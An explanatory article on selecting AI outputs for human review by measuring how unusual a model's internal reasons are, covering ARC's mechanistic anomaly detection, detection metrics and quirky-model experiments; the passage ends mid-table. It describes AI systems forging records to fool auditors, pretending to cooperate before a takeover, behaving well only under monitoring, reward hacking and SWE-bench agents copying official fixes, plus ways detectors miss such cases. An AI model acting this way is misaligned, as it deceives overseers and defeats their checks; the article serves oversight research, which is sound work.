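# Choosing which model behaviours humans should review using disagreement between internal explanations

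## Too many outputs to review, and how to choose among them

People who build and oversee AI models read samples of the models' outputs, partly to find misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour aimed at something other than what a model's developers and users intend. They can read only a small share of the outputs, so they need a way to choose which ones. One proposal is to pick outputs that the model seems to have produced for reasons unlike those behind outputs that people have already checked and judged normal.

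The proposal draws mainly on mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process, even if the input and output look ordinary. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) started this research, and its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. The diamond may be safe, or it may only look safe because someone has tampered with the cameras.

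### Two hundred reviews a day

Suppose a company's model produces 100,000 outputs a day, and a careful reader would call 20 of them misaligned. The company's staff can read 200 outputs a day, which is their review budget. If they pick at random, each misaligned output has a 0.2% chance of being read, so the staff find 20 × 0.002 = 0.04 of them a day on average, or one every 25 days. Over a year, the model produces 7,300 misaligned outputs and the staff find about 15.

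A perfect rule would put all 20 bad outputs among the 200 that staff review each day, and the other 180 reviews would still go to harmless cases. It would find 500 times as many bad outputs as random selection does on average. Because random selection finds so few, a rule can be worth having even if nearly all the outputs it selects are harmless. A rule that finds two bad outputs a day raises 198 false alarms and misses 18 bad outputs, but it still finds 50 times as many as random selection.

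These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, and they are generous. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what two large developers have disclosed about oversight of the AI agents they use internally. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50. That is at most 0.0001% of agent activity. At that rate, the staff in the example would read one output every ten days. OpenAI's disclosures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' trajectories (the records of an agent's steps through a task) received further review, which would be one to ten outputs a day in the example.

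Bad cases can also be much rarer than 20 in 100,000, at least when the search is for one serious kind. According to The Next Web's September 2026 article *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review while searching for models that had reached the open internet. Reviewing those at 200 a day would take about 126 years. Anthropic used its own models and interpretability tools instead, but still didn't find an incident from January until August.

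Choosing which outputs people review is already mostly automated. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines four automated layers before any human response, starting with a check on the model's internal activity and continuing with AI reviewers and investigators. It is still an open question which signals should determine what reaches a person.

### Three rules for choosing

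Random choice is the baseline. It assumes nothing about what bad outputs look like, and the share of bad cases in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the share among all outputs. But when reviewers find only 0.04 bad cases a day, that estimate takes a long time to become useful.

A second rule selects outputs by output uncertainty, or how unsure the model's answer looks from outside. Two measures of this are the spread of the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers and how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. The rule is a sensible way to find honest mistakes on hard questions, but it does badly on mistakes that look certain. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) simulated sending a model's answers to financial questions to human reviewers who could check a fifth of them. Rules based on the output caught 7–25% of the confident wrong answers, while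 random choice would have caught 20% on average. This result follows partly from the design of such rules, which rank confident answers last. But misaligned behaviour may well be among those confident outputs. For example, an agent that copies a solution it was supposed to work out may show no uncertainty.

The third rule, explanation novelty, starts from an explanation of each output, in a broad sense of the word that covers any record of why the model gave it. The model's reasoning in words is one such record, and the influence of other cases on the output is another. Two more come from inside the model:

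- Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Each layer of the network passes its numbers to the next, and the last layer's numbers determine the output.
- Attributions are numbers saying how much each input feature or internal component contributed to an output. A simple method computes how strongly the probability of the output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word, and treats the words with the largest response as the most important.

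Any of these records can miss information that a model's behaviour depends on. *Poser* (2024) applied the simple attribution method to models that had learned to behave well only when the prompt contained facts such as close monitoring by employees. Those facts did not stand out in the attributions.

Explanation novelty is how far the explanation of a new output lies from the explanations in the audited set, the cases that people have already checked and judged normal. (Many papers call it the trusted set.) Suppose that a model decides refund requests for a shop, and that people have checked 1,000 of its approvals. In all of them, the attributions fall mainly on the receipt and the date of purchase. Now the model approves a request with a probability of 99%, and the attributions fall mainly on a sentence in which the customer writes that a supervisor has already agreed. This approval would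 be near the bottom of a review queue ranked by output uncertainty, but near the top of one ranked by explanation novelty, because no approval in the audited set rested on such a sentence. A high score means only that the reason is new. The supervisor may really have agreed, so a person still has to decide whether the reason is bad.

Explanation disagreement differs from novelty in that it measures how far several explanations of the *same* output differ from one another. For a single refund, one attribution method might put most of the weight on the receipt and another on the customer's name, while the model's written reasoning mentions only the date. If the three explanations differ in this same way on all 1,000 audited approvals, disagreement is high but novelty is low. For the refund with the supervisor, all three might point to the same sentence, so there is no disagreement but novelty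 is high. Evidence that one of these measures finds bad outputs is therefore not evidence that the other does.

Selecting outputs for novelty is attractive because nobody has to list the possible failures beforehand. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. A reviewer, human or AI, can miss a failure that is not on the list. For example, some agents taking SWE-bench, a test of whether an agent can fix known software faults, found the official fix by running a command that displays a project's history. When Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed such a step to an AI judge, it rated the step as routine investigation and recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

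A measure of novelty needs only examples of normal work, but a probe can be trained only if someone already has labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard version, a logistic regression that turns a weighted sum of one layer's activations into a probability. It learns the weights from the labelled examples. Probes can be very useful where such examples exist. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward for a task by a route its designers did not intend.

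### An audit of a company staffed by AIs

*A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) gives the clearest early statement of the proposal, through a story about a small company in which every worker is an AI. The owner wants the company to make money without doing anything illegal or underhand, such as starting up extra data centres without approval. A human auditor, with some help from AI, inspects the company regularly. The AIs might learn to fool the auditor, as a company run by people might try to fool the tax authorities.

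Jenner would first add an extra output to the AIs' model and train it to predict what the auditor will say. Somebody would then build an audited set by monitoring the company's activities in great detail as they happen, for a limited number of cases, to be sure that no one is trying to deceive the auditor. A detector would then compare the reasons behind each new prediction with the reasons behind the predictions in the audited set. Where they differ, the auditor would carry out a deeper audit than the owner could afford for every case.

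If the AIs have behaved well, the auditor is satisfied because the company did nothing very wrong. If they have successfully tampered with documents, the auditor is satisfied partly because he or she didn't notice the tampering, and a model that correctly predicts the approval should be relying on that failure somewhere in its computation. Such a failure never mattered in the audited set, so the hope is that it shows up as something new. Output uncertainty would be little help here, because a good forgery makes approval more certain.

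The story assumes that the deeper audit can determine whether an activity is harmful, but Jenner grants that for some activities it could not. The audited set would then have to consist of simpler cases, the detector would have to generalise from them to complicated ones, and the owner might have to treat every flagged activity as harmful. The story also assumes that bad behaviour involves unusual reasons. Jenner presents this as a hope, and there is no agreed formal definition of an unusual reason. The story contains no experiment, and Jenner uses it to illustrate the idea and does not claim that it should convince anyone.

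### Detection scores and what reviewers find

Experiments since then have mostly tested the detector without the auditor. Experimenters usually take a model whose abnormal outputs they can identify, hide the labels from the detector, and measure how well its scores separate abnormal outputs from normal ones. Many of these tests use a backdoored model, which has been deliberately trained to behave differently when a hidden trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in the input. Because the experimenters chose the trigger, they know which outputs the detector should flag.

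Related work uses "quirky" language models, which answer normally when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when the name is Bob. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fitted a detector only to Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of detectors on such models. Some separated Alice's questions from Bob's well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

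It is uncertain how much such tests reveal about real misbehaviour. Jenner and his co-authors warn in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that every benchmark with known answers might be a bad proxy for realistic cases. A backdoored model has already produced its bad behaviour during training. A scheming model, which behaves well until it has a chance to do otherwise, might misbehave without ever having done so in training, so a detector that catches the backdoored model might miss it.

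The usual score, AUROC, can also mislead when reviewers have time to read only a small share of outputs. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, show that it equals the share of errors found, averaged over all possible review budgets. In the running example, suppose a detector ranks 19 of the 20 bad outputs above every good one and the last below them all. Its AUROC is 19/20, or 0.95, and the staff find 19 bad outputs a day. Suppose another detector ranks all 20 together, just behind 4,999 good outputs. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but the staff find none of the bad outputs because they stop at 200.

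Gulati and Wunder therefore report results at a fixed review budget. When 5% of answers to mathematics problems went to review, a probe on activations found between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the model's own score for the answer did. In the example, even 5% would mean 5,000 reviews a day, 25 times what the staff can manage.

Few studies measure reviewers' work. Zhong and colleagues come closest. Their tool, Hodoscope, picks out actions that are unusually common in one group of agent runs compared with others, and they counted how many actions a reviewer must read before meeting the first confirmed misbehaviour. On three collections of coding-agent runs, the average was between one and four, compared with 6, 29 and 91 for random choice, or 6 to 23 times fewer. The tool compares what agents do and uses nothing from inside the model, so the result supports choosing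 outputs by novelty of behaviour more than by novelty of explanation. The researchers also used automatic matching rules to identify misbehaviour. Misbehaviour was common in these runs, whereas someone reading one day's outputs from the running example in random order would get through about 4,800 before the first bad one.

*EviSearch* (2026) compares selected and random review at equal effort, in a system that uses two AI agents to extract clinical trial results into tables. The system selects cells for review using disagreement between the agents' answers, without using explanations. The selected cells made up 15.6% of all table cells and contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%, while reviewing the same number of cells at random raised it to 93.00%. The figure for random review matches the expected result if reviewers correct every error they see,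 so the comparison seems to assume that reviewers make no mistakes.

Real reviewers make mistakes, but how often they do so on AI transcripts is unknown. Pistillo and colleagues found outside tests of the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, in which testers planted failures in agent records and counted how many the monitors missed. They found no published test of the people who read what the monitors pass on. As a model for such a test, they point to airport security, where the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds and records how often the screeners spot them.

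## What it means for a model to act for an unusual reason

In ARC's 2022 account of the diamond in the vault, written by Paul Christiano about joint work with Mark Xu, a model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict a picture of the diamond because it expects the diamond to stay where it is, or because it expects someone to tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. A plainer case is a language model writing a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may not know the answer, or it may know the answer and expect that the character wouldn't.

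Christiano thinks it may be impossible for a thief to take the diamond and leave the normal reason in place. Suppose the thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture normally stays the same because light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms, and the swap changes that arrangement. Even a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom wouldn't restore the normal reason. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that the thief has engineered to leave no trace. Christiano suggests that if an action did leave the normal reason intact, one could plausibly define it as not stealing the diamond.

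He states the general problem using a function f, which runs the model on an input x and returns a number for some property of the output, such as how strongly the model predicts a safe diamond. On the audited set, f(x) varies around its mean, E[f]. For a new input x∗, the problem is to find how much of the difference f(x∗) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on the audited set, and how much comes from new ones.

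In the refund example, suppose f, the model's score for approving a request, averages 2 on the audited requests and is 5 on a new one. If the receipt and the date add 1 point, as they do for similar audited requests, the other 2 points of the increase come from something else. The split is this easy only because the example treats reasons as amounts that add up. A strange request can still pass if the model handles it in the usual way.

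The focus on variation matters for a model that only pretends to cooperate. Christiano imagines a video-predicting model whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It predicts accurately in training because it has concluded that its survival depends on this, then gives false answers in deployment to help a robot rebellion. The paperclip goal explains both behaviours, so citing that goal alone would not show that the second is unusual. But in training, the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the videos, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. In deployment, they vary for strategic reasons. Jenner raises the same worry and hopes that a good enough explanation would also cover why the model expects an output to serve its goal. During a takeover attempt, that explanation would include the model's belief that it can now succeed.

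### The rule, step by step

Christiano's rule applies to a yes-or-no behaviour, such as predicting that the diamond will look safe. To keep things simple, he supposes that the behaviour has N separate reasons, of which only one applies at a time, with probabilities p₁ to p_N on the audited set. Nobody knows which of them are bad. But if people have prepared the audited set carefully, they may know that the bad reasons are rare there, and they can choose a small number ε (epsilon) that is larger than the bad reasons' total share. The rule then works as follows:

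1. Add up the probabilities in every possible set of reasons. A set is "plausibly good" if its total is at least 1 − ε of the total for all N reasons.
2. For a new case, work out what fraction of the behaviour each plausibly good set explains.
3. Score the case by the smallest of these fractions, and treat it as abnormal if the score is low.

Using the smallest fraction is the cautious choice because any plausibly good set of reasons might be the complete list of good reasons. A case that falls outside even one of these sets might therefore be bad.

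Suppose the model predicts a safe-looking diamond for three reasons: nobody tries to steal it (probability 0.60), a guard stops a thief (0.39), or someone tampers with the cameras (0.01). If ε is 0.02, a plausibly good set must have a total probability of at least 0.98.

| Reasons in the set | Total probability | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, foiled theft, tampering | 1.00 | Yes |
| No theft, foiled theft | 0.99 | Yes |
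| No theft, tampering | 0.61 | No |
| Foiled theft, tampering | 0.40 | No |

A set with only one reason totals at most 0.60, so it doesn't qualify either. If the diamond in a new case looks safe because of tampering, the case scores 0 and the rule flags it, because the set of no theft and foiled theft is plausibly good but explains none of the case. If the diamond is safe because a guard stopped a thief, the case scores 1 and passes, because both plausibly good sets include foiled theft. A case due half to a guard and half to tampering would score 0.5.

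When a case has a single reason, the rule flags it exactly when that reason accounts for at most ε of the behaviour, because the other reasons then still form a plausibly good set. So "unusual" just means rare in the audited set. If the probabilities of tampering and foiled theft were swapped, the rule would pass the tampering and flag the foiled theft. That would violate the assumption behind ε, but the calculation would not show it.

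The rule flags too many cases when a behaviour has many reasons. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely reasons. Whichever one lies behind a case, the other 999 account for 0.999 of the behaviour, which is more than 0.98, so they form a plausibly good set that explains none of the case. The rule therefore flags every case, including exact copies of audited ones. Christiano's illustration has a billion reasons and an ε of one in a billion. He regards such false alarms as mild and manageable.

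One of his remedies is a smaller ε. With 1,000 reasons, ε would have to be below 0.001, which a review team would find hard to justify. If people check 1,000 randomly chosen cases and find nothing bad, the true rate of bad cases could still be about 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks that find nothing bad, and assumes the reviewers missed nothing. His other remedy is to have the AI produce a range of plans whose reasons occur in roughly the normal proportions. A plausibly good set of reasons can leave out at most 20 of the 1,000, so it would explain at least 98% of such a batch. But this result applies only to the batch as a whole, so it is little help to someone who must pick single outputs to read.

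The number of reasons also depends on how they are divided. Guards might stop thieves in 39 different ways, each with a probability of 0.01. If each way counts as a separate reason, the rule flags every foiled theft, although nothing about the model has changed. The rule therefore needs a theory of what counts as one reason, and Christiano warns that the method depends crucially on this choice. Picking out part of an explanation has to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can label individual cases as good or bad, since one could then always exclude the case being examined.

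### When a good solution is new

Christiano thinks a more severe problem is that people sometimes want an AI to act for unusual reasons. Suppose the audited set contains only days when nobody tries to steal the diamond. A thief then turns up, and the AI stops the theft with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a reason that no audited case contains, so the rule flags the defence just as it would flag tampering.

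Replying to a comment on his introduction, Jenner distinguishes two tasks. For *in-distribution anomaly detection*, the detector can flag any input outside the range of the audited cases. For *off-distribution anomaly detection*, some of those inputs should still pass as normal, so the detector has to let the clever defence through and catch the tampering.

Selecting outputs for human review needs only in-distribution detection, provided that reviewers can tell good from bad once they look. After a false alarm, reviewers spend some time reading, and the clever defence goes ahead after a delay. For an AI that might turn on its developers, Christiano accepts flagging whatever is new and then applying oversight to it. Jenner adds that if people can rule out tampering with enough effort, they might build an audited set so broad that they don't mind flagging everything outside it. This approach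 fails if reviewers can't judge a case even after it is flagged, or if pausing the system to check would itself cause a disaster.

The rule can still flag more outputs than the staff have time to read. If the model produces 2% of the example company's 100,000 daily outputs for harmless but rare reasons, the rule could raise 2,000 false alarms a day, ten times what the staff can read. The staff could stop some of these from recurring by adding the harmless cases to the audited set. With 1,000 audited refund approvals and an ε of 0.02, they would have to clear 21 approvals based on a supervisor's agreement before the rule let the next one pass, because 21/1,021 is just over 0.02. The rule would then also pass requests in which the customer had invented the supervisor.

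For the harder, off-distribution task, Christiano suggests using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. On a quiet day or after a clever defence, the camera and plate readings both look right because the diamond is there. After tampering, they both look right because the thief has tampered with both sensors. In the first two cases, the most recent common cause of the two readings is that the diamond is safe. After tampering, it is the thief, who is further back in the causal chain.

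To use this, Christiano changes the behaviour that needs explaining to "the camera and the plate both look right". A candidate explanation must still account for 1 − ε of that behaviour on the audited set. It must now also account for each sensor's reading separately on the new input. Among the candidates that meet both conditions, the rule takes the one that explains least of the *agreement* between the sensors:

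- After a clever defence, a candidate must include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety, because otherwise it couldn't account for either reading. It must also include the link from the diamond's safety to the sensors' agreement, because otherwise it couldn't account for the audited set. Together these links explain why the sensors agree now, so the case passes.
- After tampering, a candidate can include "the thief fooled the camera" and "the thief fooled the plate" but leave out the fact that the two go together. It accounts for each reading and for the audited set, but not for the agreement on this input, so the rule flags the case.

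Two sensors may not be enough to catch a thief who leaves a replica with the right look and weight, since both readings would then come from one object on the plate. Christiano points out that the real world offers a far richer set of relationships to use. He also proposed a simple test in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. In every training case where one sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the other does, a single moving pattern called a glider has passed both. The detector should flag cases where two separate gliders happen to arrive with the same timing. But the approach depends on details of how explanations work, and he had mostly put it aside until ARC understood those details better.

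### Comparing reasons that nobody understands

Jenner argues that researchers can detect an unusual reason without being able to recognise a guard or a thief inside the model. In his toy example, the model first works out what has happened to the diamond, then predicts a picture of it if either the diamond is safe or a thief has put up a screen that shows it. Researchers study the model only on inputs without tampering. They find that a part that is active when the diamond is safe fully accounts for the predicted picture. They can see other parts of the model but don't learn what those parts do, because they never matter on these inputs. When a thief does put up a screen, the model predicts a picture of the diamond although the part the researchers know about is inactive. They can flag this output because their explanation doesn't account for it.

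The researchers could erase the label "diamond is safe", keep only the record of which parts of the model produced the picture on audited inputs, and still find the mismatch. A computer could therefore compare parts that nobody has interpreted, which may be much easier than making them understandable to people. But reviewers would learn only that a refund approval had used an unfamiliar part of the model, not what that part does.

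A reader of Jenner's post objected that the normal mechanism might itself be the wrong one. A model that learns to predict an auditor's verdicts may work out only what the auditor will believe, which could be easier to learn than whether the accounts are honest. The auditor will believe that both honest and well-forged accounts are in order. If the same mechanism produces both predictions, comparing mechanisms will not distinguish the two cases. A person who understood the mechanism might recognise it as a model of the auditor, but Jenner's method does not rely on that understanding.

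Jenner agreed that he had glossed over an important difficulty. He thinks anomaly detection needs something more when people can't check cases even with help from AI. Interpretability or Christiano's idea of using several sensors might provide it, though Jenner considers both speculative. He still expects anomaly detection to be useful where people can check cases with enough effort, for example against a scheming model. This answers only part of the objection, because in the story of the AI-run company, a forgery that goes through the usual mechanism would never trigger the deeper audit.

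### The search for a formal notion of explanation

Christiano's rule requires an existing explanation of the model's behaviour, divided into parts. ARC has tried to define such explanations as *heuristic arguments*, which are weaker than proofs. Christiano doesn't expect a proof that a complex model will keep predicting a stable diamond. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from the structure of a calculation. It treats things as unrelated until someone points out a connection, and the estimate can then change.

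ARC's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) gives a small example. Three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A circuit outputs 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of being all ones, so if the pairs were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 1/16. The actual probability is 1/8 because the pairs share x₂. Noting the shared input corrects the estimate and is, in ARC's sense, part of the explanation of what the circuit does.

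When Filan (2023) interviewed Xu about this work, the hope was that a formal theory of such arguments would provide a mathematical definition of mechanistic anomalies. The explanations could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, since an algorithm would read them. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* acknowledges that the plan still requires progress in interpretability, though towards a less ambitious goal than many interpretability researchers have.

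For years ARC had no standard for when an explanation was good enough. In 2025 it adopted the *matching sampling principle*. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on m random inputs and take the mean, which gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by m. The principle is a conjecture that every network has an explanation that lets a "mechanistic" method estimate this average at least as accurately in about the same computing time. The explanation must be roughly no longer than the network's list of parameters. An explanation could meet this standard by simply stating the answer, so the full version requires accuracy on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

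ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, the explanation so far suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic method gives 100/2ⁿ, because it counts only the 100 tested inputs unless the explanation includes a reason for the pattern. This caution is appropriate when searching for scheming models.

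The first tests of the principle used untrained networks. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presented a method that beats sampling on multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of layered network, with wide layers and random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), builds on a technique that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022.

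A network with random weights has no learned reasons to compare. Training can make complicated patterns in the activations important, and the method would need some form of advice about which to track. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC on random networks, describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". ARC's *AlgZoo* is about trained models that nobody has yet interpreted, even though they have fewer than 1,500 parameters.

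Anomaly detection has become a side project at ARC. In late 2025 it was still a definite part of the plan, as a way to catch outputs that an automated catastrophe detector had approved for an unusual reason. In 2026, ARC's Mike Winer listed it as optional in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview of the work. He believes it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked, but he writes that nobody has stated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to say how it would work. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, although they have mostly set the work aside while they try to explain why models perform well.

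Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its plan as a bet that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, and a second bet that finding such explanations for neural networks is feasible. He thinks the first is very likely true and gives the second less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still believes that explanations would help to train models according to the causes of what people observe, which was the point of the diamond example. But ARC has spent little time on this recently, because finding explanations at all is probably the main obstacle. Meanwhile, experimenters have built detectors without defining what a reason is. Many of these only measure how unusual a model's activations are compared with those on the audited set.

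## Measuring distance from audited cases inside the model

These detectors turn the comparison of reasons into a distance between lists of numbers. To build one and use it for review, a team would take four steps:

1. Run the model on every case in the audited set.
2. Record a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, from inside the model for each case.
3. Fit a description of normal to these vectors. It can be as simple as their average and how much they vary around it.
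4. Record the same kind of vector for each new case, score how badly it fits the description, and send the cases with the highest scores to reviewers.

The team has to decide which numbers to record and how to measure distance, and these decisions determine what counts as an unusual reason.

### What to record

Activations are the easiest choice. In the language model Llama 3 8B, each layer passes on 4,096 numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. A team might record these activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Much of this information may have no effect on the answer. For example, the activations behind a refund approval would differ if the customer wrote in capital letters, even if the model still approved the request because of the receipt and the date.

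A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. A common version computes the list as z = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the vector of activations, W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. Training favours lists that are mostly zeros but still contain enough information to reconstruct x. Researchers call the entries features, and hope that each stands for a single concept, such as a claim to authority. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) turns about 4,096 activations into 16,384 features for some of its models, with around 100 features active on a typical input.

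One way to compute attributions for a model's components is activation patching: researchers run the model, replace one component's output with its output from another run, and see how the answer changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a shortcut that estimates all the effects together:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · g

Here a is the component's output on the input under study, and a′ is the replacement. The gradient g holds the rate at which the answer's score changes with each number in a. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

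Suppose an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, outputs (3, 1) on a refund request. The replacement output is (1, 1), and the gradient of the approval score with respect to the head's output is (0.5, −2). The estimated effect is (1 − 3) × 0.5 + (1 − 1) × (−2) = −1, so making the replacement would lower the approval score by about 1.

Computing all the estimates takes two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, which gives the gradients. For GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1,200 attention heads, Nanda calculates that this takes about 30,000 times less compute than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt. The formula assumes that the answer's score changes linearly as a moves to a′. In practice, Nanda finds that it works decently for small pieces, such as one head's output, but badly for a layer's whole state.

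Johnston and colleagues believe they were the first to use the method to make vectors for anomaly detection. In the simplest version, they replaced each head's output with its average and estimated the effect on the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". This gives each layer a vector with one number per head. A head's output can be unusual and its number still close to zero if the answer hardly depends on that head, so these vectors reflect the reasons for the answer more closely than activations do.

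Researchers had already used a simpler kind of attribution to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong label. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) masked one pixel at a time and recorded how far the probability of the chosen label fell. The drops were more spread out for adversarial images than for ordinary ones. A detector that measured this spread at several layers reached AUROCs between 0.964 and 1.000 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, across two networks and six kinds of attack. But the researchers trained it on 1,000 labelled adversarial images, so it did not have to detect bad cases after seeing only normal ones.

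### How to measure distance

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a vector x lies from the audited average μ, in units of the audited cases' own variation:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number varies across the audited set and how the numbers vary together.

In a simple example, each vector has two numbers that vary independently. Both average 0 on the audited set, with variances of 1 and 0.01, so their standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. A new case at (2, 0) is two standard deviations from the average and scores 2/1 = 2. A new case at (0, 0.5) is a quarter as far from the average in ordinary distance, but it scores 0.5/0.1 = 5 because the audited cases vary little in that direction.

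This weighting is deliberate. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints*, which scores the change in activations from one layer to the next, reports that signs of misbehaviour are clearest where normal inputs produce little variation.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore divides each number's deviation by that number's standard deviation on normal inputs, as in the example.

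The full formula also gives a higher score to cases that break the usual relationship between the numbers. Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. A new case at (1, 1) scores about 1.0, but one at (1, −1) scores about 4.5 because the combination is unusual, even though neither number is unusual alone.

Estimating Σ takes many audited cases. The 1,000 refund approvals can vary in at most 999 independent directions, so in a space of 4,096 activations the matrix has no inverse and the formula can't be used. A team could treat the activations as independent, or keep only the directions in which the audited cases vary most. The second option can discard useful signals. EleutherAI, the research group behind the studies of quirky models, got an average AUROC of 0.871 with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on one model's activations,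 and 0.796 when it kept only the main directions.

The Mahalanobis distance also treats the audited set as a single cloud. If half the audited cases lie near −10 and half near 10, their average is 0, and a new case at 0 gets the lowest possible score although no audited case is near it. The local outlier factor, which Markus Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, avoids this by comparing a case only with its k nearest neighbours in the audited set:

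density(x) = 1 / (average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours)

LOF(x) = (average density of those neighbours) / density(x)

A score near 1 means that the case is about as crowded as its neighbours. Suppose that coding tasks in the audited set are typically 0.1 apart and refund requests 2 apart. A new case at a distance of 1 from the coding tasks scores about 1/0.1 = 10, while one at a distance of 2 from the refund requests scores about 2/2 = 1. (The full definition never counts a neighbour as closer than that neighbour's own k-th nearest neighbour, which keeps near-duplicates from distorting the score.)

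With a sparse autoencoder, a detector can count the features that are active on the new case but were never active on the audited set. If no audited approval activated a feature for claims to authority, that feature adds 1 to the count for the request that mentions a supervisor. But the count stays at zero if the model only combines familiar features in a new way.

A whole model can also serve as the description of normal. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce the studied model's activations on ordinary prompts. The two models' activations should match on ordinary inputs and differ when the studied model does something those prompts never brought out, so the remaining mismatch is used as the score.

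Every method has to deal with many layers. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints*, backdoors showed up most clearly in the middle layers of Llama 3, somewhat later in Qwen and in the late layers of Gemma 2. A team with no examples of bad behaviour can't tell which layer is best, so it would have to combine scores from all of them.

### Alice, Bob and 30 other names

Johnston and colleagues tested these vectors and scores on quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and follow a faulty rule for Bob. In the addition task, the model says whether a completed sum is right, and Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another task, the model says whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's rule is based on whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "not". The model often gives the same answer for Alice and Bob, so a correct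 output can come from the faulty rule.

The audited set contained Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, and the test set contained both characters' questions from the hardest quarter. For addition, difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number. A good detector must pass Alice's hard questions even though they differ from the audited ones.

With this split, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* had reported an average AUROC of 0.95, using the Mahalanobis distance on the outputs of probes at every layer. But every audited prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by responding to its absence. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They used four of the Alice-like names in the audited set, and the other twelve in the test along with twelve Bob-like names.

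The change made the task harder. Detection using the Mahalanobis distance on activations from Mistral 7B got worse or failed to improve on every task except modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), and on many tasks it got much worse. EleutherAI also reran the original method with the new names and got significantly worse results, so at least part of the earlier success had depended on the names.

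### Results on two models

The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each task. The table gives the AUROC for telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's, using the local outlier factor and combining all layers. A dagger marks tasks on which the model had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob.

| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attributions | Llama, activations | Llama, attributions |
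|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
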